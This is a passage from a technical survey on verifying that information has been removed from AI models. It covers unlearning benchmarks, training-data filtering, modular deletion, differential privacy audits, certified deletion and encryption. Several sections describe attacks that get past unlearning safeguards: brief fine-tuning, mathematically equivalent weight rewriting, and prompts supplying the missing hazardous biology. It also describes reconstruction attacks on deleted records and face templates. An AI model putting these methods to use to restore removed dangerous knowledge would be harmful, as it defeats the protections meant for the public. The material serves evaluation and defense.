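Other researchers had run into the same problem by accident. A method called ECO used a classifier to detect dangerous questions and then scrambled them. The classifier had learned to rely on the heading that the testing software put above each question, which often included the word "college" when the subject was harmless. Without the heading, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

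Separate question sets can also hide damage to retained knowledge. Thaker and colleagues took harmless exam questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forgotten material. This should have made the questions easier, and the original model's accuracy generally rose, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by about 28 percentage points. They also combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first and got the second right, as it should. One unlearned model refused to answer either question, and the model unlearned with ECO answered both correctly.

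Later work has improved the benchmarks without removing the basic weakness. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, put the main methods and measures in one framework so researchers could compare them. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which a model scores well because it no longer uses the original wording, but its rephrased answers still reveal the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* adds that related facts the model retains may still imply a forgotten fact, so a test should cover those too.

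In October 2026, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* warned that meeting a benchmark's criterion is not evidence that the information is inaccessible. TOFU's criterion, for example, compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a retrained model, and the method passes if a statistical test gives a p-value above 0.1. Such a p-value means only that the test did not detect a clear difference, and a test with few questions will miss many differences.

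The table lists the results that a tester is most likely to see and how to read them.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned model regains the information much faster than the comparison model | The unlearned model had kept it | Whether an attacker with less data or access could get it |
| Both models learn it equally fast | The attack taught it to them | Whether another attack would separate them |
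| The unlearned model learns it more slowly | Strong suppression, or damage | Whether longer training would bring it back |
| The score rises for letters but not for written answers | The model has become better at choosing options | Whether it holds knowledge that it can't put into words |
| The score rises together with general ability | The attack repaired a damaged model | How much forgotten knowledge also returned |
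| No attack works, and the model is otherwise intact | The information resists these attacks | Whether a stronger attack exists |

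## Judging models that were never given the information

Even if an unlearned model survives many attacks, a stronger attack may still recover the information. Some developers try to avoid this problem by keeping the information out of the training data. Others confine it during training to parts of the model that they can later remove. With either approach, the claim that the information cannot be recovered depends on how the developer built the model as well as on how it responds to attacks, so both have to be checked.

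### Filtering the training data

The full filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for their *Deep Ignorance* models has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look, and stay in the training data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

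The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the "strong" version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. The "weak" version used the second stage only in the final part, where it removed 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues report that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, the general exam, while the weak one had little effect.

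When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance on the dangerous biology questions. They also resisted further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Attackers had needed no more than a few hundred steps to undo earlier methods, which developers apply after training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

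This result is much better than any in the earlier tests of unlearning, but 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the data to be harder to get, since the benchmark's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

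### How quickly a filtered model can learn

Other experiments differ widely in how much text it took to undo a filter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia with the biology articles removed. The model then needed 85 million tokens of biology text to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model four times as large on educational web pages with the medical documents removed. That model needed 100,000 tokens of medical research papers to catch up with an unfiltered model.

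The two studies used different data, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the most efficient training settings for each attack. Their measure may also exaggerate how much medicine the model learned, because their unfiltered model had trained on web pages and the filtered one could catch up partly by learning the vocabulary and layout of research papers. Predicting medical text and answering medical questions are different skills, so anyone claiming that a model resists further training should specify the test.

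Glarou and Jaggi raised the figure to 2.1 million tokens by regularly training the model to predict some of the removed documents badly. But a developer who does this can no longer say that the model never saw those documents.

In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) presented a more serious challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They attacked the published Deep Ignorance models by training them briefly on some of the biology questions. They also attacked a version of the filtered model that they had rewritten in a mathematically equivalent form, which gives the same answers but learns differently. The table shows the accuracy after the attack.

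| Model | Questions used in the attack | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The table does not fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance. The first column partly measures how fast a model memorises answers the attack has just supplied. On the other questions, the rewritten model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though with only three runs per model, that gap could be due to chance. The experiment was also much shorter than the original attack. Still, it shows that part of the filtered model's apparent resistance came from the form in which its developers happened to publish it.

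Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model can completely lack a piece of information and still learn it in a single training step. In their example, the input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs a·x. When a = 0, the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. One training step can change a to 1, which makes the model always right.

The claim that a model does not contain some information is separate from the claim that nobody can easily teach it that information. If an attacker has to supply the facts, nothing has been recovered, and the first claim still holds. A developer worried about misuse also needs to show that the model is hard to teach, which requires its own tests.

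### Keeping knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed gap in its knowledge. The developer would have to train another model to fill the gap for a trusted laboratory or to remove something else later. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to avoid this. It reserves some of the weights for a sensitive subject and lets texts labelled with that subject adjust only those weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

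This method can also limit the damage from unlabelled texts. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to reserved weights, but left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. Once some weights specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too. A filter that missed the same texts would have let the model learn from all of them.

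A successor called GRAM gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied it to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject. Deletion also withstood further training on half a million tokens about as well as filtering did, though the team says this much training represents an attacker with limited resources.

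In the main experiment with these subjects, however, training on the sensitive texts also changed the shared weights about half the time. A model without its virology module has therefore still been trained on virology, and the claim that it has lost that knowledge depends on tests, as it would after unlearning.

### Natively Unlearnable LLMs

A separate module for every source would be impractical if any of millions of documents might have to go. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, address this with a design called NULLs, in which sources share neurons in different combinations. (A neuron here is one of the small computing units in a model's layers.) They tested it on a one-billion-parameter model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, as follows:

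1. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are active for every article, and a pool of 8,000 others.
2. The article's title serves as the seed for a random number generator, which picks 100 neurons from the pool. The same title always gives the same 100.
3. During training, the model processes the article with the shared neurons and those 100, and the rest of the pool stays off.
4. To unlearn the article, the developer stops using its combination.

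An article's facts tend to end up in its own neurons, though nothing forces them to. Every article changes the shared neurons, so a detail that appears only once is soon overwritten there. Each neuron in the pool serves only about one article in 80, so a detail stored there meets much less interference. Once the article's own neurons can predict the detail, the shared neurons have little left to learn from it. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons.

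Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average of several plausible wrong ones. They then compared switching off an article's neurons with retraining the model without the article, and sorted the facts into three groups:

- **Unique facts** appear only in that article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
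- **Inferred facts** also appear only in that article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway.
- **Shared facts** appear in other articles too.

Switching off the neurons removed most of the unique facts and left the inferred and shared ones, much as retraining did. The unlearning methods gradient ascent and NPO damaged shared facts about as fast as facts found only in the target article.

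The team also trained a model on web pages and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With that source switched off, the model learned held-out passages under a relearning attack no faster than a model trained without the books. By contrast, the attack reversed NPO within ten steps.

But switching neurons off does not change the weights. If a company published the model, anyone who knew an article's title could generate its combination of neurons and switch them back on. The method therefore only suppresses the information, even though the results match retraining. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer can make the removal permanent by setting those neurons' weights to zero, but their experiments only switch them off. Permanent removal would also use up the pool of neurons. Each article uses 1.25% of it, so deleting about 55 articles would destroy half the pool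 (0.9875⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5) and damage what the model knows about millions of others.

### Facts that a model can work out

A correct answer does not prove that a model was given the source, because the model may have inferred the answer. Suppose an article about a lighthouse near Bergen names its keeper in 1890 and says that the lighthouse is in Norway. A model that was never given the article can easily infer the country, but not the keeper's name. Requiring an unlearned model to fail both questions would therefore mean requiring it to do worse than a model that was never given the article.

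"The model does not hold this information" can therefore mean that the model can produce no more of it than if it had never been trained on the source. That is the right standard for someone who wants their article or record removed, and it can be checked by comparing the model with one retrained without the source. The phrase can also mean that the model cannot produce the information at all, which is what matters for a weapon design or a person's home address, and even a perfectly retrained model can fail this standard while meeting the first.

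A model's ability to reason can widen the gap between these two standards. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made three small models forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, then gave them problems that called for the forgotten one. Without hints, the models never recovered nine of the algorithms. Two of the models were versions of the same four-billion-parameter model. The version that reasons at length before it answers recovered ten algorithms, and the other recovered six. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, the reasoning version succeeded 55.5% of the time and the other 8.6%.

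Some of these successes may have been memories that unlearning had failed to remove, and the reasoning version may just be better at programming. Zhao and colleagues take the nine failures as a sign that language models have limited ability to invent such algorithms. But the largest model they applied unlearning to had 12 billion parameters, so the failures are weak evidence of what the strongest models can now work out. Developers who claim that a model cannot derive something have to test the claim again on each more capable successor. Reasoning helps much less with arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers, that do not follow from anything else.

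The prompt can also supply information that the model lacks. When Zhao and colleagues described the missing algorithm step by step, the two models that reason at length recovered all 20. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did well on dangerous biology questions when the prompt included a summary of a paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such summaries, but further training combined with the summaries defeated every defence the team tried.

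A model that can search the web may find such a paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker could then usually find it too, so the model may add little. The model may still help a beginner choose between papers or apply them. A developer should therefore say whether its claim covers the model alone or the product with its search tools, and test that version.

### Checking the filter

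A filter that misses a small share of documents can still leave many in the training data. Shilov and colleagues report that the Deep Ignorance filter caught 98% of its target documents, and that only 44% of the documents it removed were targets. If there were a million target documents, 20,000 would remain. Relevant text can also appear in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases in English web pages.

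Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of training data in two ways, removing either whole documents or individual words and phrases wherever they appeared. An unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained without the documents, and about a 7,000th to match the one trained without the words and phrases. Removing whole documents had evidently left much of the useful medical text in place.

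A filter's accuracy on test documents poorly predicts what a model will learn from the filtered data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several filters at Anthropic using documents written by a language model. The filter that scored best on those documents did badly on real training data. When the team used it as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without filtering. Developers should therefore judge a filter by testing a model trained on the data it keeps.

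Paraphrases and translations need a separate test, because either can avoid every term on a keyword list. A developer can add known examples to the raw data, in each language the model will learn, and count how many the filter misses. If the aim is to remove a person's details, the examples should include nicknames and descriptions that don't give the name.

The developer also has to filter every later stage of training, including examples written by other models that may have learned the information. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on documents with deliberately wrong biology, and even those documents often raised scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the models better at guessing. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation between sources in NULLs survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

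Results from small models may not apply to large ones. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter misses may matter more. Glarou and Jaggi found that larger filtered models were no harder to teach. The amount of text needed to undo the filter fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, as the models grew from 113 million to about a billion parameters.

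### What developers have disclosed

Several AI companies say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it measured success. Stella Biderman, a senior member of the team, told Fortune (2025) that the companies could do this work but were "incredibly secretive" about it.

In a study by Chen and colleagues, published by Anthropic, filtering lowered an experimental model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. The model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Even the unfiltered model's score was low for this benchmark, since always picking the longest answer does better on the biology questions. Chen and colleagues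 left tests of further training and of information in the prompt to future work. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. It says it filtered their training data for hazardous biology, using filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half, which reduces what a model learns but still leaves it with some knowledge of the subject. OpenAI then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, and reports that the result stayed below its threshold for "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. METR (2025), an independent evaluation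 group, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

That is useful evidence about how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the released model. It does not show what the filter contributed, because OpenAI did not report the same test on an unfiltered version. For GPT-5, OpenAI says only that it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data", and does not give the amount that remains. To support a claim that filtering had kept information out of a model, OpenAI would have to train a matching model without the filter, perhaps at a smaller size, and publish both results.

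## What mathematical guarantees and encryption do and do not settle

An attack test covers only the attacks that someone ran. A claim that must also hold against attacks not yet invented needs a mathematical proof. For published statistics and trained models, the usual guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the output.

### Differential privacy

A randomised procedure M, such as a training run, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

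Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy with a small ε, every output is almost as likely without any one record as with it. The term δ allows for rare outcomes that break this limit. It should be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published one random record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead a particular attacker to decide that a record was in the training data. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the attacker's true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

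true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can catch at most about 2.7% of real cases if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit. Applying the definition to the outputs that the attacker does not flag gives a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − false positive rate − δ), but at ε = 8 this limit is still 99.97%. The table uses the lower of the two limits and ignores δ.

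| ε | Most real cases an attacker can catch at 1% false positives | Best possible accuracy in the membership game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The derivation assumes nothing about how the attack works, so the limit holds even for an attacker who has the model's weights, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset. The limit does not stop anyone from learning facts about a person that the output would reveal even if that person's record were left out, such as Terry Gross's height from the national average.

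Developers usually train differentially private models with a method from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), by Abadi and colleagues. At each step, the program works out how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise in proportion to that size. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. More noise gives a smaller ε, which means a stronger privacy guarantee, but usually makes the model less accurate.

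VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. In 2022, Google reported an ε of 8.9 for a much smaller model that suggests the next word on Spanish-language phone keyboards. A higher ε means a weaker guarantee, but the keyboard model's figure covers everything one person's phone contributed, while VaultGemma's covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens.

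### Records and patients

If a guarantee of ε covers one record, it weakens to kε for someone with k records. VaultGemma's ε of 2 per passage becomes 20 for a person with ten passages in the training data, which is too weak to guarantee any meaningful protection. Medical datasets also often contain many records per person. In the mammography data that Knolle and colleagues used, 19,429 women contributed 360,159 images, an average of about 19 each.

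The team trained models on the mammograms and on electrocardiograms with several levels of differential privacy, applying the guarantee to each record separately. Stronger protection lowered the risk to patients. In most settings, the attack's AUC stayed within the theoretical limit of the record-level guarantee for every patient, but at ε = 1 it exceeded that limit for some patients.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the team included or left out all of a patient's records together, so the datasets they compared could differ in many records. When they first tried sampling records individually, patients with several similar records appeared safer than they were. To guarantee privacy to each patient, a hospital has to treat all of that patient's records as a single unit in the calculation and add more noise to reach the same ε.

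Choosing the unit that a guarantee protects is harder for ordinary text. A person's address may appear in letters that other people wrote, so even a guarantee that covers everything she wrote herself would not fully protect her address.

An attack can still fail when ε is large. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* found that models trained with too little noise for a useful guarantee still resisted known attacks better than models with several unproven defences. Knolle and colleagues, however, found that protecting every patient takes more noise than earlier work had suggested. At ε = 8, a developer has to rely on attack results like these and should not present the theorem as the reason for confidence.

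### Auditing the code

The guarantee also depends on the program doing what the proof assumes. A privacy audit checks this by experiment. The auditor makes up a distinctive record, trains many models with it and many without it, and runs a membership attack on them. Rearranging the earlier limit gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If the measured rates imply a larger ε than the developer claims, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the proof or the code contains an error.

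*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) reports such an error in published code for recognising handwritten digits, whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21. The auditors trained 100,000 models with one altered image and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged 4.9% of the first group and 0.17% of the second as trained on the image. At ε = 0.21, it should have flagged at most about 0.2% of the first group. They concluded that the true ε was at least 2.79, with less than one chance in ten billion of being wrong. The code's estimate of how much one image could change the model was too low, so the code added too little noise.

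Even code without bugs may not match the proof. Many programs shuffle the training data and work through it in order, while the usual calculation of ε assumes a fresh random sample at every step. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited models trained with shuffling and found that developers had overstated the models' privacy by up to four times.

A clean audit can't prove that a claim is true, because a better attack might find more. The number of models also limits what an audit can show. With 1,000 models in each group, even a perfect attack could not show that ε was much above 5.8. Nobody can train thousands of large language models for an audit, so Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, train only one. They make up many records, include each in the training data with probability one half, and count how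 often the attack correctly guesses which ones were included.

### Certified deletion

Differential privacy limits every record's influence from the start. Other methods come with a proof that the developer has removed a record after a request. Retraining from scratch is the simplest, and SISA, a method that Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), makes it cheaper:

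1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer.
2. Each shard consists of several slices. The developer adds them to the training one at a time and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To delete a record, the developer returns to the copy saved just before that record's slice and retrains only that one model from there.

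With 20 shards, a single deletion requires retraining on at most 5% of the data. But a hundred random deletions would affect nearly all the shards. Each model is also usually less accurate because it is trained on less data.

SISA guarantees that the remaining models are statistically the same as if the record had never been there. The guarantee covers only the record, so the models may still hold the information if another shard contains a paraphrase. It also assumes that people decide what to delete without looking at the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung et al., 2021) used an attack on SISA to show that the guarantee can fail when people do look, for example when they request deletion because of what a model reveals about them.

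A model's weights alone can't prove that the developer carried out the deletion. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights, so an inspector would need to check the training process.

Certified removal, which Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids most of the retraining. The developer estimates how the weights would differ without the record and corrects them in one step. This correction is slightly inaccurate, so the developer must have added enough noise during the original training to hide the error. The guarantee has the same form as differential privacy, except that it compares the corrected model with one retrained without the record. Any output must be almost equally likely from either model.

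The proof works for simple models such as logistic regression, where the error has a known limit. A developer can apply the method to the last layer of a neural network, but the guarantee then does not cover anything the earlier layers learned from the record. The errors also add up over many deletions, so the developer eventually has to retrain the model.

### Comparing the models before and after deletion

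Neither guarantee covers an attacker who has kept the old model. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of ten employees, $52,000. One of them asks to have their data deleted, and the company publishes a new average for the other nine, $50,000. The new average contains no information about the deleted salary, but anyone with both averages can calculate it: 10 × $52,000 − 9 × $50,000 = $70,000.

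The same subtraction works on linear regression, which predicts a value y by multiplying each of a record's features x by a weight and adding up the results. If θ is the list of weights and A is the sum of xxᵀ over the original records, then deleting one record and retraining exactly gives

A(θ_before − θ_after) = (y − x · θ_after) · x

The left side is therefore a multiple of the deleted record's features. Most regressions include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the attacker can work out the multiple, then x, then y. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) estimated A from public data of the same kind and used this method to recover deleted records almost perfectly.

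The comparison also works on more complex models, though it reveals less. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Min Chen and colleagues (2021) found that an attacker with the models from before and after a deletion could often tell that the deleted record had been in the training data, even when the original model alone revealed little. Asking for deletion can therefore expose someone whose presence in the data was previously hard to detect. Withdrawing the old model helps only if nobody kept a copy. Deleting many records at once makes the comparison harder, and differential privacy limits what it can reveal.

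### Encrypted templates

The guarantees of differential privacy and exact deletion hold however much computing power an attacker has, while encryption protects data only as long as the attacker lacks the computing power to break it.

Encrypted face matching protects the stored templates only if the server doesn't hold the decryption key. Otherwise, anyone who broke into the server could read every template. Rahimi and colleagues therefore assume that the key stays with the sensor that scans the face. Even so, their attack recovered templates in about 11,000 attempts using only the system's yes-or-no answers. If a system returns a similarity score, 512 attempts can be enough, because each score gives the attacker one linear equation in the template's 512 numbers.

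A fuzzy extractor, which Dodis, Reyzin and Smith introduced in 2004, avoids storing the template. At enrolment, it turns the template into a secret key and public helper data. Later, any template that is similar enough produces the same key when combined with the helper data. Dodis and colleagues proved that the key looks random to anyone who has only the helper data, if the template is hard enough to guess.

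Faces do not meet that condition. The helper data must reveal something about the template so that the system can correct small differences. One standard code uses 511 bits to carry 76 bits of information, so the helper data may reveal up to 435 bits (511 − 76), and the proof is useful only for templates with more min-entropy than that. At a false match rate of 0.1%, an attacker has only about 10 bits to guess, as with fuzzy commitments, and a better construction could not change that.

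Encrypted matching also depends on certain mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. Rahimi and colleagues ran their experiments on CKKS, an encryption scheme based on a problem called Ring-LWE, in which an attacker has to recover a secret from equations with small random errors. The equations follow a regular pattern that makes the scheme faster. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern to solve some versions of Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE.

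Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that these problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that use the affected standards to do nothing for now. These statements are compatible because the result describes how the computation the attack needs grows for extremely large problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten systems in use.

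The group's estimates do not cover encrypted face matching, which may be more exposed because the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block of numbers. The US standards keep that size at 256 and add more blocks for extra security, while schemes such as CKKS typically use a single block of several thousand numbers or more.

Any claim that encryption protects face data has to hold for decades, because people can't change their faces and a thief can keep an encrypted file until someone breaks the scheme. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Moving to a new scheme does not protect copies already taken.

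The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are unrelated to the Ring-LWE result and do not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had previously planned.

### InstaHide

If a scheme has no proof, or its proof rests on a new assumption, people have to judge it by the attacks it has survived. In 2020, researchers at Princeton proposed InstaHide, which had no proof, as a way to train models on private images without showing the images to anyone. It blended each image with several others and then randomly flipped the sign of each pixel's value.

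InstaHide's designers published 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones and challenged others to recover the originals. Within months, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered all 100 in recognisable form. They discarded the signs of the pixel values, trained a network to tell which encoded images shared an original, and solved for the originals. InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize a few weeks after the team announced the attack. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, the team also proved that no scheme of this kind can satisfy a strict definition of privacy and still be useful.

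### HAWK

HAWK, the signature scheme mentioned at the start, had far more evidence behind it. It lets people prove that a message came from them, and it is secure only if nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. Its designers had stated the assumption it relied on, estimated how much computation an attack would take, and provided a small version for others to try to break. HAWK had also passed two rounds of review over two years at NIST, the US standards institute.

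In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that the company's model had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in the kind of cryptography attacked. One copy of the model had judged the central idea infeasible before another made it work. The table shows the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key. The figures for the two larger versions of HAWK come from *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026).

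| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (small test version) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack halves the size of the underlying geometric problem but lowers the exponents in the table by only 28% to 41%, although Anthropic describes it as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server, but the attack is still impractical against the larger versions. The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main advantage was efficiency, so they withdrew the scheme.

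The two years of review had produced several warnings about HAWK. In 2024 other researchers found a hidden symmetry that broke its original security assumption, and the designers reworded the assumption to exclude it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that anyone who found another symmetry of the right kind could halve the scheme's security in bits. They thought it plausible that no other easy symmetries existed, and took their results as support for the new wording. NIST was also concerned about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", according to *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

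Claude found such a symmetry, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) separately refuted a claim about HAWK's guarantees when an attacker supplies a specially made public key. HAWK's signature verifier hardly checks whether a key is valid.

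### What surviving review is worth

HAWK's two years of review are weaker evidence than they sound, because its assumption was new, the designers had to amend that assumption once, and experts had described what a successful attack would need. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that too few people have studied even the older problems behind public-key cryptography to rule out better attacks.

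Anthropic spent about the same amount attacking AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data since 2001. Claude sped up the best attack on a weakened version, which uses seven of the ten rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The faster attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. It does not work on the full cipher. AES has been reviewed for much longer than HAWK, which probably explains part of the difference in results. The design also matters, because a public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure, while Green explains that designers deliberately make ciphers like AES messy.

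Review worked for HAWK, since the attack came before anyone relied on the scheme. Most of the unlearning methods described earlier have had much less scrutiny, and in some cases only their own designers have tested them. A developer who cites past review as evidence should say who attacked the method, how much effort they spent and how close they came. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to publish the same details about their work on encryption, including the systems they failed to break.

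## What laws and regulators accept as proof

In most places, data count as anonymous if the chance of anyone identifying a person from them is low enough. Data protection law does not require a mathematical proof of this. Most of the law's duties do not apply to anonymous data, so organisations have a strong reason to claim that their data are anonymous.

The table compares the main legal tests with a US standard for wiping disks. The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law, HIPAA is the US health privacy law, and NIST is the US standards institute.

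| Test | Attacker | Tolerated risk | Who has to show it | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone who may get the data, using means they are reasonably likely to use | "Insignificant" | The organisation responsible for the data | Until identification becomes likely |
| HIPAA, list of identifiers | Not specified | Not specified | The hospital or insurer | No expiry date |
| HIPAA, expert | An expected recipient with reasonably available information | "Very small" | An expert, in writing | No fixed term, though experts often set one |
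| UK motivated intruder | A determined, competent person without special skills | "Sufficiently remote" | The organisation responsible for the data | Until the next review |
| NIST disk wiping | From someone with ordinary software to a modern laboratory | Recovery should be infeasible for that attacker | The disk's owner | No expiry date |

None of the legal tests sets a numerical limit on risk, but some regulators suggest one for particular uses. For example, the European Medicines Agency's guidance on publishing clinical reports proposes a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09 per record, or about one in 11.

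### The US and UK tests

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify health data. Under the first, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and full-face photographs. It can keep the year of a date but not the day or month. It can also keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover.

These rules work well against the attack on Governor Weld's records. Eighty birth years and two sexes give 160 combinations, so even the smallest permitted area would have about 125 people for each combination. But the rules don't restrict diagnoses or prescriptions, which can also single someone out.

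The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient. Under government guidance from 2012, knowing about published re-identification methods does not count as actual knowledge. A hospital that knows about the New York study by Jiang and colleagues could therefore still rely on the list.

Under the second route, a statistical expert determines that the risk is very small and documents the methods and results. This is closer to a proper test, because the expert has to consider who will receive the data and what other information they could find. But the hospital chooses the expert, and the expert decides what "very small" means.

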